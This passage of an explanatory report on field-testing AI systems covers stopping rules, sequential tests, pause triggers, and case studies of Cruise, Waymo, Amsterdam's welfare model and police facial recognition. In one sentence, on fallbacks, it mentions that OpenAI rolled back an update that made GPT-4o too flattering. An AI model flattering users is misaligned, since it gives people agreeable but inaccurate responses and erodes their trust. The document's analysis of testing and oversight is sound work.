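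| Look | Pocock | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 (final) | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Haybittle-Peto is the easiest rule to use. It suits a small team that expects to finish the test and would stop early only for an overwhelming result. O'Brien-Fleming is extremely strict at first and becomes less strict as data accumulate, so it suits a test whose early cases may be unrepresentative, for instance because staff are still learning to use the system. Pocock's limits offer the best chance of stopping early, but a final p-value of 0.03 doesn't count as significant, which is hard to explain to a hospital that has waited a year for the result.

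Checking the results early needn't make a test much larger. In simulations of software tests with 500 users per version, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that adding one early check with O'Brien-Fleming limits raised the maximum number of users per version to at most 519.

All three sets of limits assume the organiser knows when the looks will happen. Field tests rarely keep to a schedule, so error spending is often more practical. The organiser decides beforehand how much of the 5% risk to use by the time a given share of the data has arrived. If the look planned for the halfway point happens at 53%, a statistician recalculates the limit. The number of looks can also change, provided the organiser has already fixed the spending formula, according to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*.

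A Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove blood clots after a stroke used error spending. Its researchers planned interim analyses after a quarter, half and three quarters of the patients. They stopped the trial at the first analysis, with results from 174 of a planned 690 patients, because the p-value of 0.004 was below the limit of 0.0125.

An organiser may also stop a test because it has little chance of showing a benefit, which statisticians call futility. Researchers testing intensive control of blood sugar after a stroke stopped after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients, when 20.5% of those given the treatment had recovered well, compared with 21.6% of those without it. Amsterdam likewise ended its welfare pilot because of disappointing results. Ciolino and colleagues recommend treating futility limits as guidance rather than binding rules, since the system may still help with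 a secondary outcome or in one group of people.

The final report should explain whichever stopping rule was used. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, lists both the interim analyses and the stopping guidelines among the items to report. A reader who sees "p = 0.04" needs to know whether it came from the first look at the data or the fifth.

### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

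If an organiser stops a test early because the system appears to work, other people will start using it, and a mistake could expose thousands of them to something useless. To stop for harm, the organiser needs only enough evidence to make it wrong to expose more people. Stopping for harm by mistake delays a useful system, but another test can correct the mistake.

The limit for harm is therefore usually looser. An organiser might require a p-value below 0.001 to stop early for benefit but only 0.05 to stop for harm. With five looks at the 0.05 level, a system that makes no difference has about a 7% chance of being halted for apparent harm, which is an acceptable risk for most tests. The figure is half of Pocock's 14% because the other half of the false findings would show a benefit.

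A looser limit still requires judgement about the system's benefits. Researchers testing atabecestat, a drug for people in the earliest stage of Alzheimer's disease, stopped the trial after enrolling 557 of 1,650 participants because some had serious rises in liver enzymes. A drug that was clearly preventing dementia might have justified more risk. For this reason, Ciolino and colleagues advise reviewers to look at harms and benefits together.

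### Counting harms one case at a time

The clinic with the phone assistant could check the results after every call instead of at scheduled times. Suppose its receptionists wrongly delay 1% of callers, so the clinic would tolerate that rate from the assistant, but not 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of stopping an assistant whose true rate is 1%, and a 10% chance of clearing one whose true rate is 3%.

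The clinic can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald described in 1945 and manufacturers used for quality control during the Second World War. After each call, the clinic calculates how much more likely the result would be if 3% of calls ended in a harmful delay than if 1% did. A harmful delay is three times as likely, so it adds ln 3, or 1.10, to a running score. A correct booking is slightly less likely (97% against 99%), so it adds ln(0.97/0.99), or about −0.02. Adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios.

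The score starts at 0, and the two error rates set the limits:

- The clinic stops the test at ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. At this point the results are 18 times as likely at 3% as at 1%.
- It clears the assistant at ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, when the results are 9.5 times as likely at 1% as at 3%.

Staff don't have to calculate any logarithms during the test, because the clinic can print the rule on a card:

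| Harmful delays so far | Stop if they all fall within the first | Clear the assistant after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 111 calls |
| 1 | – | 166 calls |
| 2 | – | 220 calls |
| 3 | 22 calls | 275 calls |
| 4 | 77 calls | 330 calls |
| 5 | 132 calls | 385 calls |

It takes about 54 correct bookings to offset each delay. If the true rate is either 1% or 3%, the test takes roughly 220 calls on average, whereas a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 390.

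An assistant cleared after 111 calls without a delay could still have a rate above 1%, because by the rule of three those calls rule out only rates above about 2.7%. The test takes longest when the true rate lies between the two chosen values, averaging well over 300 calls if the rate is near 2%. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this is one reason medical researchers have rarely used Wald's method. The clinic should set a maximum number of calls and decide beforehand what to do if it reaches that number without an answer.

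With the error rates in this example, the clinic is more likely to clear a bad assistant than to stop a good one. Swapping the two rates protects patients better, and is the better choice for most systems that can hurt people. If the clinic does this, three delays within the first 54 calls stop the test, and it takes 142 calls without a delay to clear the assistant.

The rule also depends on finding out about harms quickly. If the assistant takes 50 calls a day and the clinic needs two days to discover a delay, another 100 people will call between the third delay and the end of the test. The clinic should therefore start with a few calls a day.

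### Triggers that need no statistics

Some events should pause a test at once, regardless of the system's score. One is a death that the system may have caused, because nobody should wait for a second death to estimate a rate. In a clinic that treats very ill people, some will die whatever the system does, as in the second Penda trial. In such a clinic, the rule could require an outsider to examine each death within two days, and pause the test unless they can rule out the system as a cause.

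A serious failure that nobody can explain is another reason to pause. If the phone assistant tells someone with chest pain to ring back on Monday and the engineers can't work out why, they can't predict which other callers will get bad advice. If they find the cause, they may be able to exclude the affected cases and continue with the rest. The team whose kidney model failed on PNG files could have kept running it on JPEGs.

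The test should also pause if monitoring fails, for example because the log has stopped recording or the supervisor is ill. Harm could then go unnoticed, so a lack of reports wouldn't show that the test is safe. The organiser can program the system to run only while the log is working.

Finally, a breach of the plan should stop the test even if nobody has been harmed, because the authority approved that plan and the subjects consented to it. This rule would have required the Zurich researchers to stop when they switched to personal profiles without approval.

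### Who can stop a test, and what happens to the people in it

Anyone who supervises the system should be able to pause it without asking a manager, as the physicians in Boston could. Restarting it should require the agreement of someone outside the team, and the plan should name that person and say what evidence they need. Otherwise the people who want the test to continue can overrule a pause within the hour.

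If a trial has an independent monitoring board, as Penda's did, only the board and its statistician should see the interim results, according to Ciolino and colleagues. Researchers who know that the system is slightly ahead may treat people differently, which can bias the comparison. Because the board can only advise, the sponsor should have to record its reasons if it rejects the advice.

Stopping a test doesn't undo its effects. Like the start-up with its faulty update, the clinic would have to review the affected cases, starting with the callers who are still waiting, and tell anyone the assistant had wrongly delayed. Some harms appear later. The Alzheimer's researchers immediately stopped giving the drug but followed participants for another six months.

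The organiser also needs a fallback in case the test is stopped. A software company can often restore the previous version, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. A clinic testing a phone assistant should keep enough receptionists to answer calls until the test is over, because otherwise stopping the assistant would leave callers with nobody to talk to.

### Cruise in 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had not detected that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

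The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response to the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator. The afternoon after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided there was too little data to justify this, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

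The argument has some force. This was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, according to Luu's notes on the report, and a few more days of driving would probably not have produced another crash like it. But the sample size did not matter, because by then the engineers knew that a car could pull over with a person trapped underneath, and more miles of ordinary driving would not change that. A rule requiring a pause after any serious injury would have spared the executives from weighing that danger against the company's interests. It might also have allowed less drastic measures than grounding every car, such as putting safety drivers back in them.

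Cruise also failed to give regulators a clear account. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met with officials the next day. The staff who led the meetings planned to rely on a 45-second video to show what had happened, but the internet connection kept failing, and they didn't mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023) stated that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel could not establish conclusively which video Cruise had shown the department, but found that staff had intended to show the full one. The department heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

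On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment because of the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. The car had been operating under the deployment permit, but the department suspended the testing permit too, reasoning that the test cars might behave in the same way. Cruise could request a hearing, but this would not delay the suspension. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension and allowed the company to test with a safety driver.

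Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, also omitted the dragging. The company later admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and introduce a safety compliance programme, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

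### Waymo's freeway pause in 2026

Waymo has twice taken its cars off freeways without waiting for an injury, but the second time California acted first. In May 2026, several of its robotaxis drove into freeway sections closed for construction, and the company paused freeway driving. It updated the software as part of a recall and began returning to freeways at the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

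The update didn't solve the problem. Three cars entered another construction closure on 5 November, and the incident with the highway patrol followed a day later. On 11 November, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Days after the order, Waymo extended the pause to its freeway routes in other states, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It therefore isn't clear that Waymo would have stopped without the regulator's order.

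The state and the company both did better here than in the Cruise case. The order came five days after the second incident and before anyone was hurt. It covered only the roads where the cars had failed, so Waymo could keep driving on city streets, where it had a long safety record. Cruise had lost permission to operate without a driver anywhere in the state, partly because the department could no longer rely on what the company told it.

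The weak point was the return to freeways in July. A stricter rule could have required Waymo to show beforehand that the update worked, or taken the cars off freeways automatically after the next incursion. This time, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). A numerical threshold would make this condition easier to judge. For example, driving through 300 varied closures without an incursion would rule out a failure rate above about 1%. Waymo could run these tests on a closed track or with safety drivers, without putting road workers at risk.

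### The case against stopping early

A test that stops early for benefit tends to exaggerate that benefit, because it is most likely to stop when chance has made the system look better than it is. In the earlier example, each group has 770 cancers, and AI raises the share found at screening from 74% to 80%. At the first of five looks, each group has about 154 cancers. The observed improvement must then be about 12 percentage points, twice the true one, to meet Pocock's limit, and about 16 points to meet the Haybittle-Peto limit. A stricter limit makes a false early finding less likely, but it also makes the estimate more exaggerated if the trial does stop early.

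The exaggeration isn't always visible. In the Brazilian stroke trial, the estimated benefit barely changed when researchers added the 47 patients who had enrolled but not yet completed follow-up. With so few patients added, this was a weak check.

Stopping early also leaves slower outcomes unmeasured. If the MASAI researchers had stopped at their first analysis, they would not have learned whether AI support kept interval cancers within the agreed margin. A test that stops for benefit after a few hundred cases reveals little about rare harms.

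Stopping for harm carries a different risk, because people go back to current practice, which may be no safer. Suppose the clinic's receptionists delay 4% of urgent callers, and the 1% figure was too low because it came from complaints, which most delayed patients never made. An assistant that delays 3% would probably fail the sequential test, and going back to the receptionists would then harm more patients than keeping it. The clinic can avoid this by measuring the receptionists' mistakes in the same way as the assistant's, over the same weeks. If it doesn't yet have those figures when the score reaches 2.89, it could have a receptionist check every booking while it collects them.

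## Two public-sector tests judged step by step

Amsterdam tested a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation, and police in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice tested live facial recognition. Most of these tests went wrong at more than one of six steps: the question, the design, consent, monitoring, the decision to stop or continue, and the use of the result.

### Smart Check's question and model

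When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check.

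The city asked a clear question: could a model send fewer people to investigators than caseworkers did, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups? Bias was a sensitive subject because the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over this in 2021.

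Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model, which the city disclosed to journalists. It was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how much each feature of an application adds to the score. The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

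The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudices of the caseworkers who chose which cases to investigate. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. Because of this difference, a threshold that suits the training cases can flag far too many ordinary applicants.

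### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city also had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share that it flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
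| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but the measure understates the problem for people who had done nothing wrong. On the city's measure, the rate was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants, but among people with nothing to investigate it was 70% higher.

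No model could have satisfied all four measures at once. If one group really has more faulty applications than another, closing the gap on one measure generally opens a gap on another. The organiser therefore has to choose one measure and explain the choice to the people it affects.

### The run without consequences

The city first tried the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, but their findings had no effect on the applicants. This was a sensible first step, much like a silent run.

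The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The city's data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the model trained on it wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

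However, the correction increased the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

The researchers who repaired the kidney-scan model tried it silently on new patients before relying on it. Amsterdam, by contrast, next tested its system on new applications in the live pilot. A second silent run might have revealed the new biases before they affected anyone.

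### The claimants' council

The city presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent claimants. Because of the council's comments, the city used fewer features and dropped age. But after three meetings the members still opposed the project, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They considered it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

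The city went ahead with approval from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

An advisory committee doesn't need a veto, but this one represented the applicants and had refused, and the city's public description of the pilot mentions no way for them to opt out. The city should at least have asked its elected council to vote. Van de Poel's conditions for experiments require approval by a democratically legitimate body, and telling the council about a finished plan doesn't meet that requirement. If a city ran a similar pilot under Article 60 of the AI Act today, it would probably need each applicant's consent.

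### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the city's own entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. One employee was to check each application the model flagged, a second was to investigate if necessary, and a third was to make the final decision. The city trained staff not to trust the model too much.

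The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications worth investigating. Its biases had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, giving 800 people of each sex, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate between the first model's rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The true rate for women could then plausibly be anything from 2% lower than the men's to about 50% higher.

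De Koning said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he wanted about 12 more months of testing. On the same assumptions, it would take about 9,600 applications to show that an unbiased model wrongly flagged men and women at rates within 10% of each other. Another year at the pilot's pace would have helped by bringing the total to roughly 8,000, but it would also have exposed more applicants to a model that had just failed on accuracy.

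### Did caseworkers check the same applications?

The sources disagree on how the city screened applications while it used the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model "fully replaced" the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. According to the register, enforcement staff checked the applications that the model flagged, while benefits staff handled the rest and could still refer any of them for investigation.

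The answer affects how much the pilot proved. If caseworkers screened every application independently, the city could compare their results with the model's over the same months, and its finding that the model was no better is fairly strong. If the model replaced them, the city had to rely on caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. In the register's account, staff knew which applications the model had flagged, so their judgement was not independent, and nobody systematically looked for faulty applications that the model had missed.

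The register's version is the most plausible. In it, people looked at the applications but no longer did the old screening, which could explain both of the other versions. But the register entry describes the plan for the pilot, and staff may have departed from it. The city could have avoided the problem by having caseworkers screen a few hundred randomly chosen applications without seeing the model's output.

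### Stopping, and going back to biased caseworkers

Rutger Groot Wassink, responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the elected council in November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city had judged the pilot on bias and on how well it performed compared with caseworkers, but the published accounts give no numerical limit for either. The decision was therefore partly political. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm.

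Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers who were biased too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. This would have been a strong argument if Smart Check had been fairer or more accurate than the caseworkers. But it was no more accurate, it flagged more people, and by the end it was wrongly flagging the same groups as the caseworkers did, so replacing them with it would have spread a similar bias over more investigations.

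The objection does show that the city still had work to do. The city had evidence of bias in its ordinary procedure and promised a report on it, but postponed the report several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said claimants had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It handled outside scrutiny unusually well. Data protection law prevented it from giving journalists the applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them and sent back the totals. The tests showed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a bias the city had not checked for. The journalists still had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

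### Four police tests of facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares faces in a camera feed with a watchlist of photographs. If a face is similar enough to one of the photographs, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

| | London | South Wales | Berlin | Nice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2016 to 2019 | 2017 to 2020 | August 2017 to July 2018 | Three days in February 2019 |
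| Trials | 10 | 69 | 1, in two phases | 1 |
| People on the watchlist | 42 to 2,401 people of interest to the police | Usually 600 to 800 people of interest | 312 volunteers, then 201 | 8 volunteers in the identity check |
| Alerts | 150 | About 2,900 by March 2018 | Volunteers only | Volunteers only |
| Arrests | 9 | 18 by March 2018 | None intended | None intended |

The Berlin test, at Südkreuz railway station, had the best design for measuring accuracy. Each volunteer carried a transmitter that recorded when they passed the cameras, so the organisers could count how often the software missed someone. Police can't do this with wanted people, because they don't know which of them walked past. However, the German interior ministry had not defined success beforehand. It announced an accuracy of 80%, but Yeung and Li, whose comparison of the four tests supplies many of these details, cite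 recognition rates between 12% and 65.8%.

In Nice, the volunteers included one person in disguise and another whose photograph was 40 years old. These were useful challenges, but the sample was so small that the software's true failure rate could have been as high as 31% even if it had recognised all eight people. The cameras also covered a controlled entrance to the carnival, so the results are weak evidence of how the software would perform on a busy street. The city called the test a success and announced plans for longer ones.

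In South Wales, the software improved a great deal. Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police’s Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, found that officers accepted only 3% of alerts as correct at the Champions League final in June 2017, but 46% at Six Nations rugby matches after the force had installed a new algorithm. They reported 144 correct alerts and 2,755 false ones overall, but the false count appears to include about 690 alerts with unknown outcomes, so it overstates the confirmed errors. The system also froze and crashed in large crowds, a serious weakness in a tool for policing football matches.

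### Why London's system was "81% wrong" and 0.1% wrong

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, observed the last six London deployments, in 2018 and 2019. They analysed 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 of these as not credible and tried to stop 26 people, four of whom they lost, mostly in crowds. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one. These numbers produce several error rates:

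| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 34 of 42 alerts | 81% | Alerts that did not lead to a confirmed match |
| 14 of 22 stops | 64% | Stops of the wrong person |
| 16 of 42 alerts | 38% | Alerts that officers dismissed |
| Wrong matches out of all faces scanned | 0.1% | A passer-by's risk of a false alert |

News reports used the first figure, 81%. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the Metropolitan Police (the Met) preferred the last figure. The 81% is too harsh as an error rate because it counts all 20 unchecked alerts as wrong, when some of the people officers dismissed or lost may have been on the watchlist. Fussey and Murray warned about this in a footnote.

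The 0.1% figure is a fair measure of how likely the camera is to pick out a shopper by mistake. But almost no one in a crowd is on the watchlist, so a system can score well on this measure even if most of its alerts are wrong. In a later pilot at London railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That false alert amounted to 0.0003% of the faces scanned but 100% of the alerts.

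The 64% is the most useful London figure for deciding whether officers should act on an alert. Human review was also a weak safeguard, since officers had judged all 14 of those wrong matches credible. Fussey and Murray thought officers tended to assume that an alert called for a stop.

None of the four figures shows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. The Met put police staff on a separate "blue" list to monitor the system, which could give some idea of that number. But a wanted person might avoid the cameras, while staff helping with a test don't.

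### Consent in the street

The Met put up signs and handed out leaflets, but at first people had no way to avoid the cameras. It published information about the trials on its website only in July 2018, after the first five trials. It based its "community impact assessments" for the Stratford deployments on police statistics and intelligence, without asking residents. A survey published after the trials found that 57% of Londoners considered police use of the technology acceptable, but fewer than half of those under 40 did. General public support is not consent from the people the cameras scanned.

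Mixing research with policing also meant that some officers treated avoiding the camera as suspicious, when in research it counts as declining to take part. In Romford, police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he covered his face. In another incident, five plain-clothes officers led a 14-year-old black schoolboy into a side street before discovering that the system had misidentified him.

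In Berlin, blue signs marked the route through the facial recognition area and white ones marked a route around it. Passengers who noticed and understood the signs had a real choice. Critics argued that anyone whose face the software scanned was a research subject and should have given informed consent. The volunteers' consent was also incomplete, because the organisers had not told them everything the transmitters recorded. Nice offered a similar choice of entrances and used signs to tell visitors about the test.

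### The Bridges judgment

Edward Bridges, a privacy campaigner in Cardiff supported by the human rights group Liberty, challenged two of the South Wales deployments, one of them at a peaceful protest against an arms fair. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

The Court of Appeal found three main faults. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist, which could include anyone the police wanted intelligence about. In its data protection impact assessment, which is meant to identify risks to people's rights beforehand, the force wrongly concluded that the cameras did not interfere with the right to privacy. The force had also not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. It had relied on the developer's assurances, but the developer had not let it examine the training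 data.

The third finding matters to any public body that buys AI, because the buyer still has a duty to look for discrimination when the supplier withholds information as a trade secret. Even without the training data, the force could have met at least part of this duty by testing the software on volunteers from different groups.

The court accepted that the police's common-law powers were a sufficient basis for using facial recognition, provided that clear rules limited how they used it. South Wales Police later resumed deployments. The court's reasoning also applies to London. Fussey and Murray had concluded a year earlier that a court might well find the Met's trials there unlawful.

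### Operations under the name of trials

Yeung and Li argue that the London and South Wales tests were really police operations. Officers arrested people, and the consequences were the same as if the force had adopted the technology permanently. An operation can also be a test, but only if its organisers set out what they want to learn. Neither force specified what level of performance would count as success, so no result could clearly have counted as failure.

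London's deployments often did not fit their stated purpose. The Met put cameras at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford, although local officers linked much of the area's crime to homeless people, few of whom went there. It also changed the watchlists, cameras and software between deployments, which made the results hard to compare. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the British measurement institute that evaluated the trials for the Met, attributed most of the arrests to larger watchlists, but Fussey and Murray found no clear relationship between watchlist size and the number of alerts.

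The NPL concluded that the technology would "help the MPS stop dangerous people and make London safer". Yeung and Li, quoted by Computer Weekly, objected that the NPL gave no concrete evidence for this. The NPL compared the technology's cost with that of police manhunts but left out the cost of the equipment. It equated a hunt for one dangerous suspect with a search for many people, some with no connection to serious crime. The trials also used far more officers than would normally be nearby to respond to an alert.

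In January 2020, the Met announced that it would use facial recognition permanently. The announcement did not mention the trials' findings, which led Yeung and Li to suspect that the force had called its deployments trials to calm public fears. The suspicion is plausible, but this omission doesn't prove what the police had intended since 2016. Fussey and Murray thought the staff who ran the trials were open with them and had tried to learn from each deployment.

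The police rejected much of the criticism at the time. Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner at the Met, called Fussey and Murray's report negative and unbalanced. He said that the force was testing new technology in policing and had identified wanted offenders. He also told Verdict that the Met had taken legal advice throughout. The Met had not used its chance to reply to a draft of the report. South Wales Police said in a 2018 statement, reproduced by Statewatch (2018), that nobody had been arrested after a false alert and that no member of the public had complained.

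These replies show that the systems found some wanted people, but not that the police found more than they would have by spending the same money and officers' time on ordinary work. To find out, the Met could have chosen a set of suitable days, used the cameras on a randomly chosen half, and compared arrests for serious offences per officer hour on days with and without them.

The NPL answered part of the criticism in a later study, published in 2023, which measured accuracy for the Met and South Wales Police under operational conditions. At the recommended setting, the software recognised 89% of the people it should have and gave false alerts for 0.017% of faces, or one in 6,000, according to Counter Terror Business. The study found no statistically significant differences by race or sex at that setting. The 89% recognition rate means that the system missed 11%, although Yeung and Li write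 that the study did not cover missed matches. The false-alert rate is for a watchlist of 10,000 faces. With 1,000 faces it falls to one in 60,000, because the software compares each passer-by with fewer photographs.

The Met still did things in the wrong order. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) criticised it for not publishing an evaluation of racial or gender bias before its live deployments. The Met could have tested the system with volunteers first, as in Berlin, and then run an operational trial.

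### British police use in 2026

The Met now uses facial recognition on a much larger scale. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. According to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force scanned more than three million faces with a false alert rate of 0.0003%, or about ten false alerts. If each arrest followed a correct alert, only about 1% of alerts were false, compared with at least a third in the deployments that Fussey and Murray observed. The system has therefore improved whether false alerts are measured as a share of faces scanned or of all alerts.

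Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are few, but if black people made up less than about half of those scanned, chance would produce eight or more out of ten less than 5% of the time. To check the Met's claim, an outsider needs an estimate of the share of people scanned who were black.

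In October 2025 the Met began a pilot of live facial recognition in Croydon, south London, with cameras mounted on lamp posts and other street furniture instead of on police vans. The pilot led to more than 100 arrests in three months, according to IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*. Q Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* reports one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by, and a 10.5% fall in crime in the area. The crime figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, so it is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime. The Met has already decided to keep using them, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

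British police now report accuracy as two rates: the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises when they pass, and the share of other people who trigger a false alert. National policy requires fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. This limit is very loose, since it would have allowed about 470 false alerts in the Croydon pilot.

Essex Police used testing after it had started deployments. It commissioned two studies of its software, from the University of Cambridge and the NPL. The Cambridge study came first and found that the software was better at recognising black men on the watchlist than any other group, so a wanted black man was more likely to be caught than a wanted white man. The force paused its deployments and waited for the second study, in which the NPL found a similar pattern but did not consider it statistically significant.

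Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains how the force then chose a similarity threshold of 55. A scientific adviser calculated that lowering it to 51 would increase correct identifications by 1.7% but raise the share of false alarms. Pausing was the right decision, but the force's conclusion that there is "no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes" is too confident, because its records of past alerts don't include the wanted people the cameras missed.

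The law is also changing. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), London Assembly member Zoë Garbett urged Londoners to oppose the technology in a government consultation. In November 2026 the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The Police Reform Bill would introduce the rules in England and Wales. EconoTimes reports in *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) that the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards.

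## Testing after a system is on the market

Essex Police commissioned studies of software its officers were already using on the street. Any organisation that uses an AI system has reason to do the same, because some faults appear only after release.

Suppose a hospital tool seriously injures one patient in 50,000. A year-long test on 12,000 patients has about a 21% chance of including even one such injury. If 200 hospitals that each treat 12,000 patients a year then adopt the tool, it will injure about 48 patients in the first year. The hospitals could discover the problem within weeks, but only if someone collects their reports in one place.

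Each update also makes the system slightly different from the one that passed the test. Even an unchanged system can get worse. Applicants learn which phrases earn a high score from a recruitment tool, and recruiters who once checked every score stop doing so. Google's mammography system flagged far too many women in London in 2023 because the developers had set its threshold using data from 2016.

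### Staged release

In a staged release, a company limits the damage from a bad version by giving it to a few users first. Suppose a health chatbot has a million conversations a day, one in 10,000 of which contains dangerous advice, and its developer wants to replace the underlying model. A plan might look like this:

| Share of users | Wait | Conversations with the new model | Dangerous replies expected at the old rate | Smallest rise the company would probably detect |
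|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 day | 1,000 | 0.1 | 30-fold |
| 1% | 2 days | 20,000 | 2 | 4-fold |
| 10% | 1 week | 700,000 | 70 | 40% |
| 50% | 1 week | 3.5 million | 350 | 22% |

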